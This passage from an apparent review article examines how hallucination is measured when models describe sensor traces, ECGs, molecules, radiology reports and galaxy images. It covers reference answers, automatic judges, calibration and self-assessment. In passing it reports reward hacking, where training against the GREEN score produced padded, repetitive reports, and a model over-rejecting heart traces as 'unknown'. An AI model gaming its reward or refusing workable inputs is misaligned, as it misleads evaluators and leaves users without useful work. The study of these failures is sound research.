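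Small language models do poorly when they have to infer an activity from raw sensor readings. *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) reports, without giving a rate, that models such as Llama 3 8B invented reasoning and activities that differed greatly from the true ones. The researchers therefore calculated features of the signal first and gave those to the model as text, much as Feng and colleagues do.

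Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, tried to tie each explanation to the part of the signal that supports it. They took a classifier trained to recognise activities and identified the sensors and moments that most influenced its decision. They then built a chain of reasoning in which each step cites its evidence, and trained a small language model to produce both the activity and the chain. Across seven datasets from wearable devices, the model's accuracy in identifying the activity averaged 84.4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.2%, about 18 points higher than that of the best competing method based on a language model.

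Those figures are for the activity labels, and a model can correctly answer "walking" while describing peaks that aren't in the signal. The citations are also weaker evidence than they look, because in use the model writes them itself, without any new analysis of what influenced the answer. To test whether the explanation depends on the cited stretch of the recording, one could alter that stretch and then, for comparison, an equally long stretch elsewhere.

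### Explanations of a bad day

Phones and watches also supply data for explaining how someone slept or why they moved less than usual. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, tested whether such explanations claim more than the evidence supports. They took 829 cases from three studies of American college students. In each case, a student's activity, sleep or reported mood on one day was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average.

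Three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano, explained every case under six conditions, for a total of 14,922 explanations. The researchers varied two things:

- **The evidence.** The model received only activity, sleep and mood, or those plus signals such as phone use and conversation, or all of that plus context such as location or academic deadlines.
- **The instructions.** One prompt simply asked what might have caused the change. The other told the model to keep to the listed data, mention gaps and separate observation from inference.

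An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The questions covered unsupported causes, ignored gaps in the data, overconfidence, timing errors, and claims about health or state of mind. The score is the share answered "yes", so 0 is best.

The models often described the change correctly but then added a cause that the data didn't support, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. This happened in all three datasets and with all three models. Timing errors were not the main problem. The stricter instructions made unsupported causes less common but didn't eliminate them. Extra evidence didn't reliably help, which makes sense because a longer record of calls and locations still doesn't show why someone slept badly. The added detail may just give the model more material for inventing a cause.

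The design probably encourages some of this. If a student's days followed a bell curve, about one in six would be at least a standard deviation below average, so many of the "anomalous" days may have been ordinary, with no particular cause. A model prompted to explain such a day may make up a cause.

The score also counts kinds of overreach, not false claims. The sentence "The student was anxious about an exam" might count as an unsupported cause, an assumption about missing context, an inference about a state of mind and a case of overconfidence. It would then score 4 out of 16, or 0.25. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach. Their agreement shows how clear the questions are to people, but doesn't measure how often the judge was right.

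### Diagnoses from heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is a better test of interpretation than a sleep record, because clinicians have explicit criteria for many diagnoses and can check a model's description against the trace.

*OpenTSLM* (2025) had five cardiologists review 84 explanations by a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions about ECGs, with at least two cardiologists reviewing each explanation. They judged the interpretation correct or partially correct in 92.9% of cases. When rating separate skills, they gave positive ratings for use of the clinical context 85.1% of the time, but only 65.5% for recognising patterns in the trace and 62.5% for clinical reasoning. The model therefore scored highest on the skill that depends least on reading the signal. Some reviewers were consistently more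 generous than others.

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test. A program finds the waves in each trace, measures them and applies clinical rules. For example, it records a "prolonged PR interval" if the delay between the signals that activate the upper and lower chambers of the heart exceeds 200 milliseconds in most beats. Flow charts approved by three specialists then lead from such findings to 17 diagnoses. The benchmark contains 6,443 traces. The specialists checked 147 of them, one for each route to a diagnosis in each of the two source collections, and supervised the researchers' review of the rest.

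A model first answers whether a trace shows a certain condition. Then, for each finding that the diagnosis requires, it has to:

1. choose the criterion that matters
2. decide whether the trace meets it
3. identify where the evidence is, by selecting the relevant electrode views, the stretch of the trace and the range of the measurement
4. decide whether the findings so far are enough for the diagnosis

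The table gives results for traces from PTB-XL, one of the two collections. About half the traces show the condition in question, so guessing would get roughly 50% of the first answers right.

| Model | First answer right | Every later step right |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2% | 0.7% |

The last column overstates the models' weakness, because one mistake anywhere ends the attempt. A model that got each of 12 steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 12 only 7% of the time. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too strict, but they also found that the models usually chose the right criteria and failed mainly at locating the evidence in the trace. So a fluent explanation that cites the right criteria could come from medical knowledge alone.

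*ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model designed to reduce hallucination by basing its interpretations on measurements and structured clinical logic. The model gave the best first answers in the table, 18 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but completed only 6.4% of the chains, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.2. Its training evidently helped it recognise conditions but did not make it reliable at pointing to the evidence for them.

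OpenTSLM's results on Oh and colleagues' test are hard to reconcile with the cardiologists' approval. The 92.9% approval figure includes partially correct answers, and the model had trained on the kind of question the cardiologists reviewed. The test's step-by-step format was new to it, which can lower a score even if the model reads the trace well. In a fair comparison, cardiologists would review the model's free-text explanations of Oh and colleagues' traces.

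Multiple-choice steps also don't check the explanation a model would write for a clinician. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) evaluate that explanation in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* They separate perception, identifying patterns in the signal, from deduction, applying medical knowledge to those patterns. To check perception, an AI agent writes code that looks for the described patterns in the raw recording. If an explanation mentions irregular heartbeats, for instance, the code could locate each beat and measure the gaps between them. This extends recalculation from averages and maximums to free text about a complicated signal. But the agent can make mistakes, such as mislocating beats, that may lead it to approve a false claim or reject a true one, so someone needs to test its code on traces that clinicians have already marked.

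## How far reference answers and automatic judges can be trusted

Nearly every hallucination score compares a description with an answer that researchers treat as correct. That answer can be wrong or incomplete, and when a language model makes the comparison, it can add mistakes.

### What each kind of ground truth can settle

| Ground truth | What it can settle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the input | Ring counts, averages, peaks | The formula may not match what the caption's words mean |
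| Curated in a database | Known roles and sources of known compounds | Curators leave facts out |
| Voted on by volunteers | What people can make out in an image | Volunteers can share a mistake, and a faint image may show too little |
| Simulated | Facts that no observation could confirm, such as a past merger | Simulated data may differ from real data |
| Written by experts | Findings that take training to recognise | Experts disagree, and they leave things out too |
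| Written by a model, then checked | Whatever the checkers examined | Errors that nobody looked for remain |

Checking one caption may take several kinds of ground truth. For example, software can show that the GABA ion doesn't have the four rings a caption gives it, but it can't confirm the phrase "human metabolite". A good result on one kind of ground truth also may not carry over to other data. Chiaberge and colleagues tested their merger classifiers only on simulated images, and they note that the classifiers will need further calibration for real ones.

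### True claims that the reference leaves out

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's claims are true, and the reference contains a share $c$ of those true claims. If every claim missing from the reference counts as a hallucination, the measured rate is

$$1 - pc$$

The table applies this to two models that each make 100 claims.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90 | 80 |
| True claims that the reference contains | 54 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
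| Real hallucination rate | 10% | 20% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 46% | 28% |

Model A is more accurate but appears much worse. Model B could get its advantage just by learning which kinds of facts the dataset's curators tend to record.

Real references can contain even less information than this. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MolTextNet*, examined about 300,000 descriptions from PubChem and found a median length of 13 words. The entire description of one sulfur-containing, sugar-like compound is that it occurs in the plant *Salacia chinensis*. Scored against that description, a caption that correctly mentioned the sulfur would count as a hallucination. Nearly half the descriptions were similarly uninformative.

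Researchers can test whether such gaps would change a conclusion. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared computer-written reports on CT scans with radiologists' reports. Most models made a larger number of significant errors than a fixed text that declared every scan normal. Some of the "unsupported" findings may have been real but left out of the radiologist's report. But on two of the datasets, 43% to 69% of the unsupported claims would have to be harmless for even the best-placed model to tie with the fixed text. The conclusion therefore holds unless the references are very incomplete.

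Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that a gap in the reference can also hide an error. If the generated report omits the same finding, comparing the texts can't reveal that anything is missing.

### References that models helped to write

Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write about 20,000 captions for CaTS-Bench, mostly for training. They report that a manual check of about 2,900 captions found over 98.6% of them factually correct. In their detailed results, however, 2,879 is the number of claims checked, not captions. The check probably covered closer to 1,000 captions, because only 1,005 of those claims concern an average and almost every caption in the test set (3,930 of 4,005) mentions one.

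The difference matters because one caption contains several claims. If each caption contains four and errors are independent, $0.986^4$, or 94.5%, of captions have no errors. The researchers also found the claims by searching for keywords such as "peak" and "increasing", so the checkers might never have seen an invented cause.

They then compared the claims with statistics that Gemini had received in its prompt, so for averages and extremes, the check mostly measured whether Gemini copied correctly. In a smaller test, 49 of 50 captions were correct when Gemini had the statistics and other background information, but only 5 of 50 were correct without them. The captions are probably good references for the supplied numbers, but they are poor evidence that Gemini can read a time series.

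The 1,746 captions in the main test had more human attention. Four models wrote drafts, and two of the researchers edited them, removing any causes that the data didn't support. Word changes amounted to 94% of caption length for border crossings but only 13% for road injuries, so many of those references are still largely a model's work.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two of the drafting models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To check whether a familiar style gives a model an advantage, they had other models paraphrase some of the synthetic captions and then rescored six models. The rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.93. But paraphrasing keeps the same facts, so this check can't detect an advantage from the choice of facts.

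SensorCaps depends more heavily on a model. Imran and colleagues had experts write some example captions to guide the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini then produced the 35,960 narrations from the recordings, some calculated features and the names of the activities. Because GPT-4o-mini was given the activity, it only had to write a justification for it, which may explain the narration that inferred "standing" from readings that showed only stillness.

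Such inferences can spread to other models. *Beyond Omni* (2026) trains a model on SensorCaps and a set of questions built from it, using about 23,800 recordings. It then tests the model on naming the activity. Because the correct names come from the original recordings, faulty narrations can't corrupt the test, but it can't detect them either.

For MolTextNet, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write most of about 2.5 million molecule descriptions. The underlying facts are fairly reliable because software identified the functional groups and the laboratory results came from a curated database. The researchers also asked the model to relate structure to properties while avoiding "unsupported or speculative links". According to one description, a compound's hydroxyl groups and thioether (a sulfur link between carbons) improve its solubility in water. Hydroxyl groups usually improve solubility,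 but a thioether contributes much less.

The automatic checks on the finished texts covered length, repetition, and whether the name and SMILES string matched, so they would not catch a bad explanation. Some errors may also come from the labels given to GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues call a compound "slightly active" if its potency falls between 5 and 8 on a logarithmic scale. A compound that works at 20 nanomolar scores 7.7, so it gets this label even though many chemists would call it potent.

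A model also helped to build the list of 97,219 chemical terms that Mol-Hallu uses. Li and colleagues gave a Llama model ten worked examples and had it label terms in two databases, then filtered the results and had people evaluate them. An error rate of 1% would mean almost a thousand wrong terms. Mol-Hallu could count an ordinary word on the list as a false entity, and it would treat a chemical term missing from the list as an ordinary word. The group also took the false terms for its preference training from this list, so a mistake could affect both the training and the score.

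For crystal descriptions, by contrast, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2025) took the dimensions of each crystal's repeating unit from peer-reviewed publications and used them to build the structures in *Stress-Testing Multimodal Foundation Models for Crystallographic Reasoning*. They call the annotations "expert-curated", which doesn't necessarily mean that experts wrote every sentence, but the central numbers come from measurements and geometry, and anyone can check them.

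The tradeoff is a narrow dataset. It covers ten materials, each at four sizes and in ten orientations, so one wrong published value could affect 40 images. The scoring is also lenient, because an error of up to 10% doesn't count as a hallucination. A model could overestimate all three sides of a cubic unit by 9% and pass on each one, but the volume would then be about 30% too large, which counts as a full hallucination.

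### Misreading the description and misjudging the fact

An LLM judge has to work out what a description claims and then decide whether the claim is right, and it can fail at either step. If a caption for an isolated galaxy says "no clear sign of a merger", the judge might misread the claim as "merging", or record it as "not merging" but then mark it wrong.

Misreading can be rare when the text is simple. Petryk and colleagues measured a 3% error rate when GPT-3.5 extracted objects from captions of everyday photographs. Medical text is harder. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports that RadGraph, which extracts findings and their relations from radiology reports, achieves a combined precision and recall score of only about 0.73–0.82. An exact copy of the reference would still get full marks, because RadGraph would make the same mistakes in both texts, but an equally accurate report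 in different words could lose marks.

An automatic judge can make errors because of its instructions. GREEN, a widely used score for radiology reports, relies on a language model to count false findings and missing findings. Its prompt, which *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces, also contains the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." A model that followed this literally would count neither, because false and missing findings each appear in only one of the reports.

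Two automatic judges can agree and still both be wrong. Imran and colleagues supported their scoring of sensor answers by showing that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar marks, with an agreement of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But both models could have rewarded the same plausible mistakes. The scoring prompts supplied the reference answer, the activity and the sensor's position, and the judges could not tell from these whether a peak mentioned in an answer was in the recording.

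Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. A judge that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 4% of the true ones will flag 45 false claims and 38 true ones. It reports a hallucination rate of 8.3% when the real rate is 5%, and almost half its accusations are wrong. If experts have measured the judge's error rates on a sample, one can correct the total with

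$$t = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

where $t$ is the true rate, $o$ the observed rate, $s$ the share of false claims that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it rejects. In this example, $(0.083-0.04)/(0.90-0.04)=0.05$. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new descriptions.

### What radiologists' error counts reveal

Radiology has the most thorough comparisons of automatic scores with specialists' judgments. In the best-known dataset, ReXVal, six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 chest X-ray studies by comparing each candidate with the report a radiologist had originally written for that study. The candidates were real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored well on one of four automatic measures.

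Yu and colleagues introduced ReXVal in 2023. According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, they found that BLEU did not match radiologists' judgements, while a score based on RadGraph was more reliable. They also created RadCliQ, which combines several scores. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes RadCliQ as the closest to human judgement in such comparisons.

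Newer scores use language models. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by their clinical importance. RadMatch, the score from Corbière and colleagues, splits both reports into findings, matches them and grades the differences. To measure agreement with radiologists, researchers usually take pairs of reports and calculate Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the score and the radiologists put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. These studies use $\tau_b$, which also adjusts for ties.

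| Reports and errors | CRIMSON | RadMatch | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chest X-ray reports, all errors | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 300 CT reports, all errors | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 300 CT reports, significant errors | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Two of four radiologists read each candidate CT report, and the four recorded 1,582 errors in total. RadMatch's small lead over the radiologists in the last row doesn't show that it judges errors better than they do, because people vary in which errors they consider significant, and two variable sets of judgements can agree with each other less than either agrees with a consistent one.

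The chest X-ray results may also make automatic scores look more reliable than they are. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of errors across all of ReXVal. Comparing only reports on the same X-ray removes differences in difficulty between patients. With this comparison, and counting only false and missing findings, agreement was 0.48 for CRIMSON, 0.40 for GREEN and −0.09 for BLEU-4. *RadEval* (2025) also compared reports within each study, on a different dataset. GREEN was the most reliable score for significant errors, but no score tracked insignificant ones.

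The best choice also depends on what one wants to measure. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) found that performance varied with the type of scan and with what the experts were rating. Older scores such as RadCliQ often agreed best with the experts' ratings of a paragraph's overall quality.

Three radiologists also reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches between findings and 93.6% of the errors it counted, but only 75 of the 100 errors it labeled significant. RadMatch seems to be better at comparing reports than at identifying which errors are significant. However, only one radiologist reviewed each decision, and they could already see RadMatch's answer, which may have encouraged agreement.

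### When experts check the image itself

Those comparisons treat a radiologist's report as the truth. Schwartz and colleagues instead had two radiologists check 200 reports, half of them written by models, against the X-rays. The reliability of one reader's error count was only 0.21, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent counts. Averaging the two readers' counts raised it to 0.35, so deciding what an X-ray shows is evidently much harder than comparing two texts.

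Other studies of specialists also found disagreement. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded the risk posed by the same generated reports and chose the same category 55% of the time. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three thoracic radiologists graded reports written by radiologists as well as by five models for hallucination and other faults, without knowing who or what had written them.

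RadRef, the score from Schwartz and colleagues, is meant to work without a reference report. It uses a VLM, MedGemma-27B, to estimate the probability of each of 69 findings in the X-ray. Each estimate combines answers to two questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.5. If the final estimate is $I$, a report scores $I-0.75$ for asserting the finding, $0.25-I$ for denying it and 0 for leaving it out, before weighting. In one example, asserting fluid around the lungs scores 0.05 because the estimate is 0.80, while asserting a widened area between the lungs scores $-0.39$ because the estimate is 0.36.

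A VLM used in place of a reference answer can itself hallucinate. RadRef, using the larger of two MedGemma models, ranked 73% of pairs of reports on the same image as the ReXVal radiologists did, excluding the 38% of pairs it scored as ties. With the smaller model, agreement was 43%, no better than chance. Even with the larger model, 23% of radiologists' reports scored worse than a blank report. The researchers did not establish whether the reports or MedGemma were at fault.

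An empty report is also a useful test of other scores. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, rated an empty report higher than one from the model MAIRA-2 in 91% of cases, compared with 55% for CRIMSON and 11% for GREEN. A score that nearly always rates the empty report higher is useless for measuring omissions, although an empty report can be better than a dangerously false one. *ReEvalMed* (2025) likewise argues that a high correlation with radiologists' error counts isn't enough to show that a score is reliable.

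### Automatic judging and expert review

The best argument for automatic judges is that they can check far more descriptions than people can. A chemist who spent one minute on each MolTextNet description would need about 20 years of full-time work. RadMatch takes 7 to 13 seconds to compare two chest X-ray reports on a pair of consumer graphics cards. Its agreement with radiologists changed by at most 0.017 over five runs. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, judged about as well as GPT-6 Astra. A judge that is too strict by the same amount with every model can still identify the better one.

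That last condition often fails, since a judge may give higher scores to longer answers or familiar phrasing. The problem gets worse when developers train a model to maximise the judge's score. Corbière and colleagues cite a case in which training with GREEN as the reward produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

Experts can notice errors that the scoring instructions don't cover, and they can go back to the scan, spectrum or structure. But they are slow and inconsistent, so using them to score everything would be wasteful. It is sensible to have an automatic judge score every description and several experts independently check a random sample against the data. The sample should include descriptions that the judge passed, because checking only those it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

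### What 64 or 41 images can establish

A small test can mislead even when the references and the judge are perfect. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases right, a rough 95% range is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For o3's result from Koblischke and colleagues, $p$ is 0.236 and $n$ is 64. The standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 0.053, so the range extends about 10 points either way. The table also includes the merger results from Chiaberge and colleagues.

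| Result | Cases | Score | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, every answer about a galaxy right | 64 | 23.6% | 13–34% |
| Combined merger models, all galaxies | 41 | 82.9% | 71–94% |
| Combined merger models, confident answers | 30 | 83.3% | 70–97% |
| True mergers confidently identified | 24 | 58.3% | 39–78% |

Narrowing the uncertainty range for the 83.3% score to three points either side would take about 600 galaxies. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 85% would take about 900 galaxies per group, or fewer if both groups classified the same images.

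Counting answers instead of images can make a test look larger than it is. GPT-4.1-mini matched 50.1% of the volunteers' answers on the same 64 galaxies, with four answers per galaxy. The formula gives a margin of error of 6 points if all the answers are independent. But one misleading image can cause several wrong answers, and if the answers about each galaxy were all right or all wrong together, the margin would be 12 points.

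Checking more cases reduces only sampling uncertainty. The margin of error for the 2,879 claims in the CaTS-Bench check is about 0.4 points, but it doesn't account for claims that the keyword search missed.

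## Whether a model's confidence reveals its errors

Experts can check only a small share of a model's descriptions, so it would help if the model's confidence indicated which ones to check first. However, "confidence" can mean several things, and they don't always agree.

### Four meanings of confidence

The table shows what each meaning would look like for the claim that a galaxy has a bar.

| Meaning | Example | How to obtain it |
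|---|---|---|
| Assured tone | "The galaxy clearly has a bar" | Read the caption |
| Stated confidence | "Bar: 90% certain" | Ask the model for a number or a level |
| Word probability | "Barred" gets a probability of 0.9 | Read it from the model's output, if the developer allows this |
| Agreement | "Barred" appears in nine of ten captions of the same image | Run the model repeatedly with some randomness |

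Tone is the weakest guide to a model's errors, because a model learns its tone from its training texts, including database entries, which rarely contain hedges. Tone can also contradict the word probabilities, as it did for the group of scientific models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested. A stated confidence of "90%" is also generated text, and it may not match the probability of the words it describes.

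Word probabilities do contain some information about errors. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured uncertainty with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the next word is $v$. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it grows as probability spreads over more words. Xiao and Wang checked verbs such as "holding" and "eating" in captions of everyday photographs. For one of their four models, 3% of the verbs with the lowest entropy were wrong, compared with 44% of those with the highest. All four models are tiny by current standards. Entropy can also be high for a harmless reason, such as a choice between two synonyms.

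### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it makes 100 claims about galaxies with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be true.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct if calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 42 (70%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 (50%) |

This model is overconfident at both levels. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the claims:

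$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.90-0.70| + 0.4 \times |0.60-0.50| = 0.16$$

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports errors of 0.16–0.27 for the stated confidence of four models and 0.03–0.11 for their word probabilities. The word probabilities had an advantage because the researchers had first adjusted them to improve their calibration.

Confidence scores help readers find errors only if wrong claims get lower scores than right ones, which is separate from calibration. The overconfident model's scores do this to some extent, since its 90% claims are right more often than its 60% claims. A model that gave all 100 claims a score of 62% would be perfectly calibrated, because 62 are correct, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the other 38. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Xiong and colleagues with separating calibration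 from predicting failures and showing that stated confidence is often too high.

### Dwarf galaxies

Most candidates found in searches for ultra-faint dwarf galaxies, the small, dim companions of the Milky Way, are spurious, so astronomers need a good way to rank them. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with volunteers on 43,677 candidates from a survey of the southern sky. The volunteers and the model saw the same panel of diagnostic plots for each candidate and received similar written instructions. Each candidate received 25 volunteer votes. GPT-5-mini labelled each one "Dwarf" or "Junk", gave a confidence level and explained its choice.

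The model did well on clear cases, where more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the volunteers had voted for a dwarf galaxy. Measured against the volunteers' verdict, its precision was 95% and its recall 89%. It also recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies, and people also found the other two difficult.

The model labelled 12,599 candidates as dwarfs. Most of these are almost certainly spurious, so astronomers would have to decide which to observe first. The model's stated confidence rose with the volunteers' votes, but it marked only 135 candidates as high confidence, which leaves about 99% of the list without a useful ranking.

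Tanoglidis and colleagues then tested whether agreement between repeated runs could serve as a measure of confidence. They ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 randomly chosen candidates and counted how often it answered "Dwarf". On average, this count rose with the share of volunteers who had voted for a dwarf. But when they grouped candidates by count, each group contained some that most volunteers had accepted and others that most had rejected. The count for a single candidate was therefore a poor guide to how people had voted on it. The averages followed the votes only because individual disagreements cancelled out.

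Ten runs are also a small sample. If the model would call a candidate a dwarf in half of a large number of runs, it could easily do so in three or seven out of ten. More runs would reduce that noise, but they wouldn't help where the model consistently disagrees with the volunteers.

### Letting a model answer "unknown"

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to answer. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to sort 5,000 Galaxy Zoo images into four types and to return "unknown" for very ambiguous images. Accuracy was lower on images that Galaxy Zoo volunteers disagreed about more, and the "unknown" option improved it only slightly.

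The same option worked well for everyday photographs with added noise. The models rejected more images as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher than without the option. The models could evidently follow the instruction, so the more likely problem is that they didn't detect which galaxies were ambiguous.

Wang and Nalisnick found more evidence for this by generating several captions for each image and measuring diversity as one minus the average similarity between the captions. Diversity rose as photographs became noisier but stayed flat as volunteers disagreed more about galaxies. A similarity score could miss the difference between "spiral arms" and "no spiral arms", but the models' agreement across repeated classifications also stayed flat.

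A test on sensor data mixed 1,000 plots of real heart traces with 500 plots of random lines. Models had to label each plot normal, abnormal or unknown. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Random lines rejected, of 500 | Real traces rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 154 | about 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 497 | about 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 500 | about 756 |
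| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | about 889 |

GPT-4o-mini rejected almost everything it was shown, including every fake. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection, but the prompt also let the model answer "unknown" for a heart trace it couldn't classify. Refusing may be right for a model that can't read heart traces, though a clinic would have little use for such a model.

### Models that grade their own reasoning

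*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge their own explanations. It used 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that photographs the northern sky repeatedly and issues an alert when something changes. Each alert included a new image, an older one, the difference between them and a list of measurements. Models classified each alert as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus, a variable star, an asteroid or a false detection, then explained their choice and scored three parts of the explanation from 0 to 5.

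All 13 configurations restated six of the supplied measurements perfectly. These measurements were already in the prompt as text, so copying them doesn't show that a model read the images correctly. The result is therefore too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that later errors come from scientific reasoning and not from reading the input.

The table gives some of the results. Random guessing would get 20% right. The last column is the correlation between a model's self-score for an alert and whether its answer was correct, where 0 means no relation.

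| Configuration | Correct | Average self-score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 60.6% | 3.99 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 51.1% | 4.19 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5, extended reasoning | 49.3% | 4.49 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extended reasoning | 48.9% | 3.99 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 41.9% | 4.89 | 0.03 |

More accurate models tended to give themselves lower scores. Across the 13 configurations, each extra point of self-score was associated with about 31 points less accuracy. But an astronomer can't use this comparison to decide which of one model's answers to doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself an average of at least 4 on every alert, although more than half its answers were wrong.

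Chen and colleagues call the match between self-score and correctness "honesty". The word suggests an intention to tell the truth, but the test comes closer to measuring how well a model predicts its own failures. The test is also indirect, because the models scored the quality of their explanations, not the chance that their labels were right. A careful explanation of an ambiguous alert could deserve a 5 and still end in the wrong label.

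Experts graded the models' explanations of one difficult alert. A senior astronomer marked about 21% of the text in the models' main and alternative interpretations as flawed or hallucinatory. Across the 12 models with usable self-scores, those scores had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the grades from five experts. This comparison tests more directly whether the models recognise faults in their own descriptions, although one alert can't establish a general rule.

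Low scores might still be useful for choosing which answers a model should recheck. The researchers took 35 low-scoring alerts for each of five configurations and showed the model its first answer without revealing whether it was right. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 51% to 80% correct with extended reasoning and from 37% to 80% without it, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning corrected six answers and made three correct ones wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected none but raised its average self-score by 0.43. Repeating the test on high-scoring alerts would show whether rechecking helps most when scores are low or helps regardless of score.

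### Stated uncertainty about molecules

The closest test for molecules uses numerical predictions instead of captions. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured properties. The models then predicted the property for 150 other molecules and stated an uncertainty for each prediction. The main tests covered how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water and how strongly it acts against two enzymes.

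The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly 0.2–0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Conventional statistical methods did about as well on the same molecules, so the weak correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Keeping only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty still reduced the error. For one of the enzymes, with 60 or more examples, the error on the half with the lowest uncertainty was typically 16–32% lower than on the full set. For TabPFN, a model built for tables of data, it was 33–51% lower.

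The stated uncertainty correlated much more strongly with a molecule's similarity to the examples than the error did. With 30 examples, the median correlation with similarity was −0.56 for uncertainty and −0.21 for error. In these tests, unfamiliarity explained little about where the mistakes occurred, though it is reasonable to expect mistakes on unfamiliar molecules.

A fourth dataset, on solubility in water, contained values that most of the models had memorised. Sonnet 5.5 overstated its uncertainty for molecules whose values at least one model could recall, with a typical error 0.42 times the uncertainty it stated. For molecules whose values no model could recall, the ratio was 1.27, so it understated its uncertainty.

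### Why invented details might vary

The argument for repeated sampling is that a model should repeat a detail it has a firm basis for and vary one it is guessing. Suppose a model describes the same plant compound ten times. If it has identified an acid group, "acid" should appear in all ten descriptions. If it is guessing the compound's source, it may name pine in one description and aloe vera in the next. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the same reasoning for a family of detection methods. One of these methods, SelfCheckGPT, looks for disagreement and contradiction between samples, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

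Different wording can hide agreement, so Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied it to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times and then judged which answers meant the same thing. If a share $P_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$, the score is

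$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i P_i \log_{10} P_i$$

A question's score is 0 if all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 if they all differ. The researchers rejected questions with scores above 0.3. This limit is lenient, since a nine-to-six split scores 0.29 and passes. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.3% on the questions that passed, compared with 51.7% on all questions.

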